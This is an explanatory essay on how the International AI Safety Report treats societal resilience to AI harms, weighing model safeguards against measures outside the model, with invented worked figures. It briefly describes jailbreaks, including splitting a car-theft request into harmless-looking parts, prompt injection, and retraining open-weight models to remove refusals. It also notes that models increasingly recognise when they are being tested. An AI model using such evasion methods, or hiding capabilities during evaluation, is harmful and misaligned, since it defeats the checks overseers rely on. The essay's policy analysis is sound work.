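# Societal resilience to AI risks in the International AI Safety Report

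## What the report means by societal resilience

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text and code or producing images. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the European Union, the United Nations and the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February of that year and was written by more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and three groups then reviewed the full report: a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives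 of companies and civil society. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

That last rule is easy to overlook. The German technology news site heise and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) both describe the 2026 edition as calling for resilience measures, but Bengio and colleagues list deciding "whether or how" to encourage, fund, develop and evaluate such measures as one of the challenges for policymakers. They start from the "evidence dilemma": AI changes faster than researchers can collect evidence about its effects, so a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Their wording is not always neutral. They write that resilience plays an important role in managing harm from AI and, in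 a passage on downloadable models, that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". These statements suggest that they think resilience matters, but they do not endorse a list of measures.

Section 3.5 of the 2026 edition covers societal resilience in eight pages. It defines the term as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harm caused by general-purpose AI. These systems include finance, education and health care. The definition is broader than the everyday sense of resilience, which is recovery after a shock, because it also includes measures that prevent a shock from doing harm.

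### Safeguards in the model and layers around it

Resilience measures exist alongside model-level safeguards, the more familiar protections that a developer builds into a model or the service that runs it. Some of these safeguards act during training. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data. It can have people rate the model's answers and train the model towards the kind they rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It can also write trick requests that draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse them (adversarial training). Other safeguards act while people use the model. Filters check requests and answers and block the harmful ones, and the developer can watch for signs of malicious use and cut off the user.

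How firmly these protections hold depends in part on who has the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. The company can monitor how people use it, and when it finds a flaw it can roll out a fix to everyone. With an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer. (Open-weight is not the same as open source, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and the data.)

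Researchers can study an open-weight model, a small company can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect, and a user can process sensitive records without sending them to someone else's server. But a user can also retrain the model to undo its refusals or run it without any filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard that works only in a closed service may give only temporary protection.

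When engineers cannot trust any single protection, they use several, an approach called defence-in-depth. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the series, used another common name for it, the Swiss-cheese model. Each protection has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but the next one will usually stop whatever gets through.

Defence-in-depth works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one attack in ten gets past each of three layers. If the layers fail for unrelated reasons, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick defeats every layer, the figure is still one in ten. Safeguards around a single model can share a weakness, since a person who downloads the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the filters. When a company that makes DNA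 to order screens the orders for dangerous sequences, its check does not depend on which model the customer used or whether that model's safeguards held. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as a further layer of defence-in-depth "at the societal level".

### The subject in earlier editions

The series covered layered defence from the start, but a section on the layers outside the model came only later. In the interim edition of May 2024, the chapter on mitigation covered only technical methods. Bengio and the other contributors left out political, legal and social interventions, but wrote that these "are equally important for addressing risks".

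The interim edition still covers much of what now falls under resilience, but in chapters on other topics. The pages on cyber offence discuss attacks on critical national infrastructure. A section on market concentration discusses single points of failure, where many critical sectors come to depend on a few AI systems. It gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until it stops responding. Such an attack on a widely used AI service could disrupt the public infrastructure that relies on it. A passage on auditing notes that other industries routinely monitor products after sale and that users often discover failures developers have missed, which is part of the case for incident reporting. The word "resilient" also appears in a remark that cyber defence competitions can lead to stronger security measures. These passages mostly describe where society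 is exposed, with less about what anyone outside the AI companies could do about it.

The first full edition followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) again limited the chapter on mitigation to "Technical approaches to risk management", with sections on assessing risks, training more trustworthy models, monitoring them and protecting privacy, but none on resilience. The chapter on risks kept its section on single points of failure and ended with a new one on the effect of open-weight models. The contributors, now 96, finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that were significantly stronger than those of any earlier model on several of the hardest tests, so the chair had to add a note at the front.

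The report added shorter "Key Updates" because, as Bengio wrote in the first one, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a single yearly publication could not keep pace with the field. That update came out in October 2025 and covered advances in AI capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. A second followed in November.

The 2026 edition dropped the word "technical" from the title of its chapter on mitigation, which is now called "Risk management". The discussion of open-weight models moved there from the chapter on risks, and the new section on resilience comes straight after it. This order makes sense because technical safeguards have limits and open-weight release makes them easier to remove, which raises the question of what everyone else can do. The resilience section stands out because the edition as a whole became narrower.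 Bengio and colleagues restricted it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but both full editions list AI companies among their reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers kept control of the text, but the companies' comments on the drafts may matter to readers because the subject includes who should pay for protection against AI.

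### The four functions

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what each does about a shock and when. The table gives an everyday example of each function, then lists the measures they suggest could help with job losses and inequality.

| Function | Aim | Everyday example | Measures for the labour market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | A bank asks for a code from the customer's phone, so a stolen password alone does not open the account | Monitoring of skills to flag occupations at risk; wider access to digital infrastructure |
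| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | A clinic's booking software fails, and a receptionist takes over by hand | Unemployment insurance; training partnerships between government and business |
| Recover | Restore normal function afterwards | A firm rebuilds its files from a disconnected backup and pays no ransom | Reskilling and redevelopment programmes |
| Adapt | Change the system so that the next shock does less damage | An insurer charges less to firms with good security, which gives them a reason to invest in it | Lifelong-learning programmes |

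The last column shows how broad the term "shock" can be. A cyberattack has a beginning and an end, but job losses from automation may spread over years, with no clear moment when absorbing stops and recovering begins. Some form of retraining fits three of the four rows. The writers acknowledge that their categories overlap and that one measure can serve several functions. The four words work better as a checklist than as a classification. For example, a hospital that has spent its whole budget on keeping attackers out can use them to see that it has no plan for a successful attack.

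The report also draws no clear line between societal resilience and technical safeguards. Human oversight of an AI system appears among the technical safeguards in section 3.3 and again among the absorption measures in section 3.5. Tools that detect AI-generated pictures and text also appear in both sections. External audits before a model's release count as a way of resisting shocks, although the auditor may be examining the same safeguards that resilience is supposed to back up. Two governments could therefore both claim to invest in "AI resilience" and mean quite different things. It is more useful to compare measures by who has to carry them out and whether they would still work after the model's safeguards had failed. A disconnected backup would still work in that case, but an audit done before release would mostly be no help.

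### Reasons for looking beyond the model

The plainest reason for building societal resilience is that safeguards fail in use. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers' measures will not prevent every incident, and they have a good deal of evidence from tests of AI models. In one crowd-sourced effort, participants found more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their own companies' policies. Some methods need no technical skill. A person can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, for instance by asking in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car and in another which of its wires need to touch, without mentioning theft in either. Developers train their models against the attacks they know about, and attackers then look for new ones. In one common type of attack, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. By developers'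 own figures, the success rate of these attacks fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

A different kind of harm can arise even when every safeguard works, because risks come from the way a model interacts with people, organisations and other technologies, including other AI models, and no developer controls all of these. The interim edition gives the example of several banks relying on the same model. They may make similar choices at the same moment and destabilise a market, even though each choice looked sensible to the bank that made it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help, because none of the banks made a harmful request. A supervisor who can see what all the banks are doing might help, as might a rule that limits their dependence on one supplier.

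Failures also spread from one system to the next. The 2026 edition gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights were still delayed. Similarly, a hospital that had secured its own computers against an AI-assisted attack would still be vulnerable to an attack on the laboratory that runs its blood tests.

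The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others. Researchers have measured the weakness of safeguards directly on AI models. The argument about interactions and cascades relies on theory and on experience with disasters, climate and health. Research in those fields suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability to technological failures and improve recovery. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on harms from AI's interactions with social and institutional systems particularly sparse.

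The difference affects how long resilience will need funding. Better safeguards might one day replace it if flawed safeguards were the only problem, but no improvement to the model would remove the need for resilience if harm also comes from interactions between systems that each work as intended. The second view seems more plausible, since banks and power grids produced failures of this sort long before general-purpose AI. How much AI adds to these failures is an open question.

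The International AI Safety Report describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". They are uneven because some, such as the protocols that organisations follow after a cyberattack, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. They are untested because there is little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against harm involving AI, and the examples in section 3.5 come from earlier risks in which AI played no part. Because they were developed for those earlier risks, measures such as backups and disease surveillance are worth having whether or not the forecasts about AI prove right. However, their past use does not show that they would hold against an attacker who uses AI to work faster or on a larger scale. A measure that works in one place also may not work in another, because the right measure depends on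 a community's language, location and economic circumstances.

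## Deciding how far to rely on safeguards in the model

A government that wants to reduce harm from AI can press for better safeguards in the models, prepare society for failures of those safeguards, or do both. Bengio and colleagues do not rank these options. They call resilience a complement to technical safeguards, but do not estimate how many incidents the safeguards will miss or say how a government should divide its budget.

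No section of the 2026 edition directly compares safeguards in the model with societal resilience. Section 3.3, on technical safeguards, notes "fundamental limitations" to how well developers can protect open-weight models. Section 3.4 covers those models, but nearly all its remedies are steps for developers and hosting platforms. They can filter the training data, let auditors examine a model before release, release it to progressively larger groups, or take down versions that someone has modified for harm. Section 3.5, on resilience, barely mentions open-weight models. A reader has to combine the sections to see why resilience matters more as these models improve.

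Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer can no longer see how people use the model. GitHub and Hugging Face, websites where developers share code and models, can take a copy down. This deters many casual users, but a determined person will find another copy or will have kept one.

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a 40-member panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models. Bengio reported in the second Key Update, in November 2025, that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Open-weight models can also make closed models easier to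 attack, because an attacker can study an open-weight model at leisure and find attacks that also work on a similar closed one.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so at the frontier the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one group has removed a model's safeguards, it can share the modified model with others, who need only the hardware to run it. Ordinary retraining on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

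### What a better safeguard is worth

In an invented example, people make 100 attempts to misuse AI. They use hosted models, which run on a company's servers and stop 90 per cent of such attempts, in 60 cases and open-weight models without safeguards in the other 40. The models help with 46 attempts, 6 on hosted models and all 40 on open-weight ones. If the companies improve their safeguards to stop 99 per cent, 40.6 attempts still get help on average. If the companies change nothing, but a measure elsewhere in society, such as a bank's check on unusual payments, stops half of the 46 from doing harm, 23 are left.

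Even perfect safeguards on the hosted models would leave 40 attempts. The outside measure would have to stop only about 13 per cent of the 46 to do as well. In general, if *h* is the share of attempts on hosted models, *s* the share of those that the safeguards stop, and *r* the share of the remainder that the outside measure stops, the fraction of attempts that end in harm is

(1 − *hs*)(1 − *r*).

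However good the safeguards become, this fraction cannot fall below (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

The formula assumes that the outside measure works equally well on every attempt. It may not, because people who can remove a model's safeguards are probably more skilled than average and may also be better at fooling a bank. If the measure stops only a fifth of the 46, about 37 are left, which is still fewer than with the better safeguards. If it stops a tenth, about 41 are left, which is slightly more than with the better safeguards.

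The example also assumes that attackers stay with the model they started with. In practice, an attacker refused by a hosted model may download an open-weight one. The table shows the results if half of those refused do this, and if no open-weight model has the capability attackers want, so that all 100 attempts go through hosted models.

| Situation (invented figures) | Attempts that succeed now | With hosted safeguards that stop 99% | With an outside measure that stops half |
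|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hosted attempts, 40 open-weight | 46 | 40.6 | 23 |
| The same, but half of those refused switch to an open-weight model | 73 | 70.3 | 36.5 |
| No open-weight model has the capability | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Better safeguards on hosted models achieve very little when attackers switch to open-weight models, but they prevent more successful attempts than the measure outside the model when attackers have nothing to switch to. Keeping the capability out of open-weight models altogether, if that is possible, cuts successful attempts from 46 to 10, a larger reduction than either improvement achieves alone.

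The figures exclude cost and weight all harms equally. An old open-weight model may write a fraudulent email as well as the newest closed model but be much worse at finding an unknown flaw in software. So how far to rely on safeguards in the model can differ by capability, and it changes when an open-weight model catches up.

### The open-weight lag and the time to prepare

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Estimates of it run from three months to a year. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in their text and at about one year in a chart caption. The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 39 tests into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to estimate an average lag of three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026)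 updated that estimate in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and found an average of four months since January.

Cyber capabilities seem to spread more slowly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same page gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

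This spread comes partly from the method and partly from real differences, because developers of open-weight models catch up faster in some skills than in others. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched each leading open-weight model to the first closed model that had scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag shows only how long before GLM-5.2 a closed model had reached 51. Someone preparing for Fable's abilities needs to know when an open-weight model will reach 60, which nobody can measure until it happens.

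Test scores may be misleading. The United Nations panel warns that a model can memorise published answers during training and then do worse on similar questions it has not seen. If this affects open-weight models more than closed ones, the true lag between them is longer than the lag estimated from test scores.

The gap is not steadily closing, either. In November 2025 Bengio described it as having shortened over time, but Edwards and Emberson found the average gap one month larger in 2026 than in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, a change too small to call a trend. For planning, four months is a sensible assumption for general capability and about six for cyber, while a full year is at the top of the range.

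The lag matters because protective measures take time to put in place. If a measure takes longer than the lag, with both counted from the day the capability first appears in a closed model, society is exposed for the difference. Suppose a health service needs 18 months to replace vulnerable software in its hospitals. It is exposed for 14 months if the lag is four months, and for six months if the lag is a year. A software fix that takes three months to install would be ready in time in both cases.

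This calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, it counts defenders' preparation time from when the capability appears, but they can start only when they learn of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. If defenders learn of it two months late, exposure lasts two months longer. Second, the calculation treats the lag as a period of safety, although attackers sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models.

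Still, it shows that a government can reduce exposure either by making *L* longer, through delaying or restricting open-weight releases, or by making *T* shorter, through preparing sooner and faster. A month gained either way reduces exposure by the same amount.

### The case for restricting or safeguarding releases

Tse and colleagues note that a developer cannot close a model again after publishing its weights. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the developer therefore keeps more options by waiting, since it can still release the weights later. But while it waits, everyone who would have put the model to good use goes without it.

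Supporters of open release often argue that a new model adds little to what people can already do with existing ones. The marginal risk of a release is the amount by which it raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a fair test for a single release, because withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already available. Bengio and colleagues see two problems with it. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, because the effect of a release depends on who uses the model and for what. Small increases also add up, even if each looks acceptable on its own. For illustration, if each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, as well as with the risk from the previous model.

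Societies also cannot absorb some harms well. Vaccines and quarantine would limit deaths in a deliberately started pandemic but not reverse them. Smaller-scale harms can be irreversible too. According to Bengio, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Removing such an image from a platform does not undo the harm to the child it depicts.

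Tse and colleagues turn these concerns into a procedure for deciding on a release. Concordia AI, the AI safety social enterprise where Tse works, wrote their framework with Z.ai. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The developer of a closed model can tolerate a somewhat more dangerous capability, because filters and account checks reduce the risk. An open-weight release lacks these protections, so Tse and colleagues want pre-release tests to trigger warnings earlier.

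They judge the risk by four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how resilient society is. Including resilience links the two kinds of protection, because it implies that a model too dangerous to release today might be acceptable in a better-prepared world. But resilience differs between countries, and a release reaches all of them at once, so a developer that judged the risk by conditions in a well-protected country would underestimate it for less resilient ones.

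Z.ai, which contributed to the framework, publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, so it knows what a developer can realistically do, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that open release is manageable. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

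Instead of withholding a model, a developer can publish one that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. OpenAI used some of these techniques on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, and reported that deliberately retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, but this kind of test matters most for an open-weight model because it examines the model after an attack on its safeguards.

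Filtering seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge, such as virology, than on a narrow behaviour, and it can remove useful abilities along with harmful ones. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, from the training data to tracking the models after release. Developers also lack a shared rule for when to publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in several jurisdictions, including the European Union, the United States and China, and finds large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standard. It proposes releasing models in tiers, with access widening as the developer demonstrates safety, and investing in societal preparedness.

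### The case for adapting society

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that controlling who gets a capability becomes harder as more companies are able to develop it, and that control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They propose adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

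Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that once someone has shown a capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A government that wanted to stop it from spreading would therefore need ever more intrusive controls over who may own computers and what they may run on them. She calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare. Her buffer is close to *L* in the sum above, so her advice amounts to working on *T* while *L* lasts.

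In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safeguards in the model are limited because a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and that better engineering would not solve this problem. A persuasive email to a company's employee may be marketing or the start of a fraud, and the model receives the same request in both cases. The employee's mail system can check the sender's address and the link in the message, so it is better placed to catch the fraud. Like the screening of DNA orders, this check also works whichever model the sender used. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society depend on those companies and so create new points of failure.

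The case for adaptation is weakest where *T* is long. Replacing old software in a power grid or building vaccine factories takes years, while the lag is months. People also need the means to adapt. The United Nations panel finds that countries in the global South are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have limited local resilience and capacity to reduce harm. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so a person in such a country may have worse protection both in the model and outside it. A company that publishes weights and relies on adaptation leaves much of the burden to people who had no say in the release.

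### What the disagreement turns on

Both sides accept that closed models give society some time, but they disagree about whether anyone can extend that time with tolerable downsides. A single open release ends it for everyone, so restriction works only if every developer near the frontier adopts it.

According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. These figures give some support to restriction, because few companies can train a leading model and an agreement between two governments would cover most of them. But the two governments are rivals, and developers elsewhere could later end the lag. Bernardi and colleagues' premise that more and more companies will reach a given capability fits the period after that capability's first year or so better than it fits the frontier.

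A less obvious disagreement is about how restricting open-weight releases affects defenders. Tse and colleagues say open-weight models benefit security teams, which can run them on their own computers, adapt them and use them to look for vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. If so, restricting releases lengthens *L* but may also lengthen *T*. Developers could avoid lengthening *T* by giving defenders early access to closed models. The offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have it, differs between cyber security and biology.

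Evidence about retraining and misuse could narrow the disagreement between the two sides. If filtered models keep resisting retraining as attackers gain experience, developers could publish more with less risk. If they fail, the choice is between withholding models and adapting to their release. Records of which models people used in real cases of misuse would show whether the invented figure of 40 open-weight attempts in the first example should be 5 or 80, but such records are scarce for open-weight models. If 95 of the 100 attempts went through hosted models, raising the safeguards' effectiveness to 99 per cent would leave about 6 successful attempts, and the outside measure would leave about 7. Under these assumptions, the outside measure leaves fewer successful attempts whenever more than about 7 per cent of attempts use open-weight models.

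On present evidence, how far to rely on safeguards in a model depends on whether an open-weight model already has the capability in question. If one does, restricting the next equally capable release does little, and the money is better spent on measures outside the model. If none does, delaying an open release is worthwhile, provided that someone uses the time to prepare. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, where no preparation would reduce the harm to a tolerable level, the case for withholding weights is strong even if it only postpones the danger.

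People from both sides worked on the 2026 edition. Casper and Kapoor were among its writers, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Toner and Bernardi reviewed it informally. This may help explain why Bengio and colleagues call resilience a complement and say no more on the question.

### Two international assessments from July 2026

Two documents published five months after the 2026 edition also address how far to rely on safeguards in the model. The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. The 2025 version divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In the new version, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add societal resilience as a fourth area because, they argue, growing misuse and malfunctions show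 that prevention is not enough. They also say more directly than the 2026 edition that nobody can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public.

Their priorities for open-weight models still begin with the model itself: testing how dangerous deliberate retraining could make it, filtering its training data, and finding ways to make it "unlearn" dangerous abilities. They regard data filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, many of those incidents do not prove that safeguards cannot work.

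The new fourth area is partly a change of label, because it includes watermarks and tools for tracing models, which Bengio and colleagues had placed among the technical safeguards. The consensus also lists research priorities and does not advise governments on how to divide their spending. The addition shows that specialists now take resilience more seriously as a research subject, but not that they rank it above safeguards.

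The United Nations panel gives resilience less prominence, even though the United Nations says the panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. For open-weight models, the panel recommends testing before publication, common safety benchmarks and help for local communities to adapt and assess the models safely. It also gives more space to the benefits of these models, including that a developer cannot withdraw access to one that a country already runs. This protects users if a foreign company changes its mind, but it also means a dangerous release cannot be reversed.

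The agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because overlapping groups produced them from much of the same research. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the United Nations panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper is a lead writer of the consensus and a writer of the report's 2026 edition, which the panel cites repeatedly.

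The United Nations panel adds that most countries depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The United States and China can debate whether their companies should publish model weights. A country without a leading developer can try to influence that decision through diplomacy, but almost all the protections it can arrange for itself are outside the model.

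## Choosing measures for a risk and testing them

Once a government decides that safeguards in the model will not be enough, it has to choose measures outside the model. Bengio and colleagues give examples of such measures and describe a cycle of piloting and revising them, but do not explain how to choose. Read together with two academic frameworks, their section supports a procedure of seven steps:

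1. Describe how a use of AI would lead to harm, in enough detail to name who does what.
2. Find the points where someone could interrupt it.
3. Look for measures that would resist, absorb, recover and adapt.
4. Check who is exposed and how well prepared they are.
5. Pilot the most promising measures.
6. Measure whether they reduce harm.
7. Keep, change or drop each one, and start again as the technology changes.

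### Tracing the path to harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path to harm into five stages. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files, and the wider impact follows when a foreign state buys them and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

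Safeguards in the model and limits on its release act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues sort the later responses into three kinds:

- **Avoid** means making the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details private. Criminal penalties also belong here, because although a court imposes them after the crime, their main purpose is to deter it.
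- **Defend** means stopping the use from doing its initial harm. The company can train its staff to recognise phishing, or let only a few people open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** means limiting what follows from the initial harm. The company can plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer learns less.

The same stages apply to unintended harm. If institutions come to rely on AI for important decisions, the initial harm is that people no longer oversee those decisions, and the impact is the damage that results from bad decisions.

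A rough calculation can help compare measures along the path. A company that faces *n* attempts a year, of which a share *p* succeed at an average cost of *d* each, has an expected yearly loss of *n* × *p* × *d*. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 2 per cent and a cost of £50,000, the loss is £1 million. Hiding contact details might cut attempts by 20 per cent and save £200,000. Training might halve the success rate and save £500,000. Tighter access to files might cut the cost of each success by 60 per cent and save £600,000.

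Together, the three measures save £840,000, less than the £1.3 million total of their separate savings, because they reduce the expected loss to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 of the original, or £160,000. Tighter access saves £600,000 in a company with no other protection but only £240,000 in one that already has the other two measures. A pilot in a badly protected organisation will therefore overstate how much the same measure would save in a well-protected one.

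However, nobody can list every path in advance. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because people cannot foresee how failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents, which act on their own and very quickly, to make such accidents a normal part of life. If he is right, part of the budget should go to measures that help whatever the cause, such as backups, spare staff and a way to switch a system off.

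### Filling in the four functions

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" and "resilience" differently from the 2026 edition. They call all three kinds of response "adaptation" and use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep producing them. In the 2026 edition, adaptation is one of the four functions of resilience. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| When the measure acts | Bernardi and colleagues | Function in the 2026 edition | Spear-phishing example |
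|---|---|---|---|
| Before the misuse | Avoid | Resist | The company keeps contact details private |
| After the misuse begins, before the initial harm | Defend | Resist, sometimes absorb | Mail software warns the employee |
| After the initial harm | Remedy | Absorb and recover | Misleading files limit what the buyer learns |
| After the event | The next round of their cycle | Adapt | The company changes who may open which files |

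The cycle in the last row has three steps. Society identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, then carries out the chosen ones and measures how well they work. The results inform the next assessment of risks.

The 2026 edition includes a table of example measures, with a row for each group of risks and a column for each function. In the row for cyberattacks, multi-factor login and regular searches for weaknesses help resist an attack. Dividing a network into sections helps absorb one, because staff can isolate the infected part while the rest keeps running. Offline backups help with recovery, while incentives for better security and reporting incidents to a qualified body help with adaptation. A final row lists measures that may apply to many risks, including public education, human oversight, emergency protocols and insurance.

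Someone planning for another risk can draw up a new row and look for gaps. A gap may be acceptable where nothing useful could fill it, but if every entry is in the first column, the plan doesn't cover what to do if resistance fails. Each entry also needs a named organisation to carry it out. Listing "quarantine" is of little use if no agency has the staff and legal power to impose one.

These examples all come from risks that did not involve AI, so anyone who borrows one should ask how AI changes the threat. A fraud team that reviews 50 suspicious payments a day may work well until AI raises the number to 500. Staff who learned to spot phishing by its bad grammar will miss a fluent message. The usefulness of an offline backup depends much less on how the attacker got in, so its past record is a better guide to how well it will work.

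### Job losses as a worked example

Bengio and colleagues suggest measures for job losses and inequality but no indicators to go with them, so a government that adopted the measures would not know whether they were working. The indicators in this table are examples of what a labour ministry could track.

| Function and measure | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: monitoring of skills to flag occupations at risk | The monitor flagged most shrinking occupations at least a year ahead | Jobs disappear in occupations it rated safe, or it flags nearly everything |
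| Absorb: unemployment insurance | Households still cover rent and food three months after a job loss | Arrears rise, or first payments take more than a month |
| Recover: reskilling programmes | More trainees than similar untrained people have work near their old pay after a year | Both groups do equally well |
| Adapt: lifelong learning | Workers in exposed jobs train before they lose them, and the next wave of losses leaves people out of work for less time | Mostly people in secure jobs enrol |

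When companies in a region start to replace call-centre staff with AI, the monitor is useful only if someone acts on its warning, for instance by opening training courses before the redundancies begin. Unemployment insurance supports workers whether they lost their jobs to AI or to a recession, so the ministry can judge it without establishing why the jobs were lost. But the ministry needs to know the cause to judge the monitor, because failing to detect a recession would not count against it.

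Retraining is the easiest of these measures to misjudge. If 60 per cent of 500 trainees have work a year later, but 57 per cent of similar people found work without the programme, it may have raised employment by only three percentage points. When a course has more applicants than places, the ministry can run a controlled trial by choosing trainees by lottery and comparing the winners with the losers. With 500 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so detecting a true effect of three points would take several thousand people in each. Even a good trial can overstate the benefit if trainees take jobs that other people would have got. Comparing whole towns with and without the programme would help reveal this.

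### When one sector holds back another

A measure can also fail because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy, anyone assessing only New York's airports would have considered their recovery a success, but airline staff could not get to work.

A service that needs several things recovers only when the slowest of them does. If an airport's runways are ready after two days but its staff cannot get to work for five because the trains are not running, flights take five days to return to normal. Spending more to open the runways after one day would not bring flights back any sooner, while getting the trains running after three days would bring them back two days sooner. The best investment for the airport here is in the railway, even though somebody else owns and pays for it.

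The worked example of job losses has a similar weak point. People without internet access can't take an online course, so wider digital access, which Bengio and colleagues list under resistance, also affects whether recovery works. They suggest that sharing data between sectors can reveal such connections. An easy first step would be to ask each organisation what it would need from outside during its first week of recovery, and then check with the suppliers it names.

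### Measuring how well prepared a society is

Before paying for a pilot, a government needs to know who is exposed and what protection they already have. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, offer a way to assess this for a country, and say that others could adapt it for a city or a sector. Their framework has three components:

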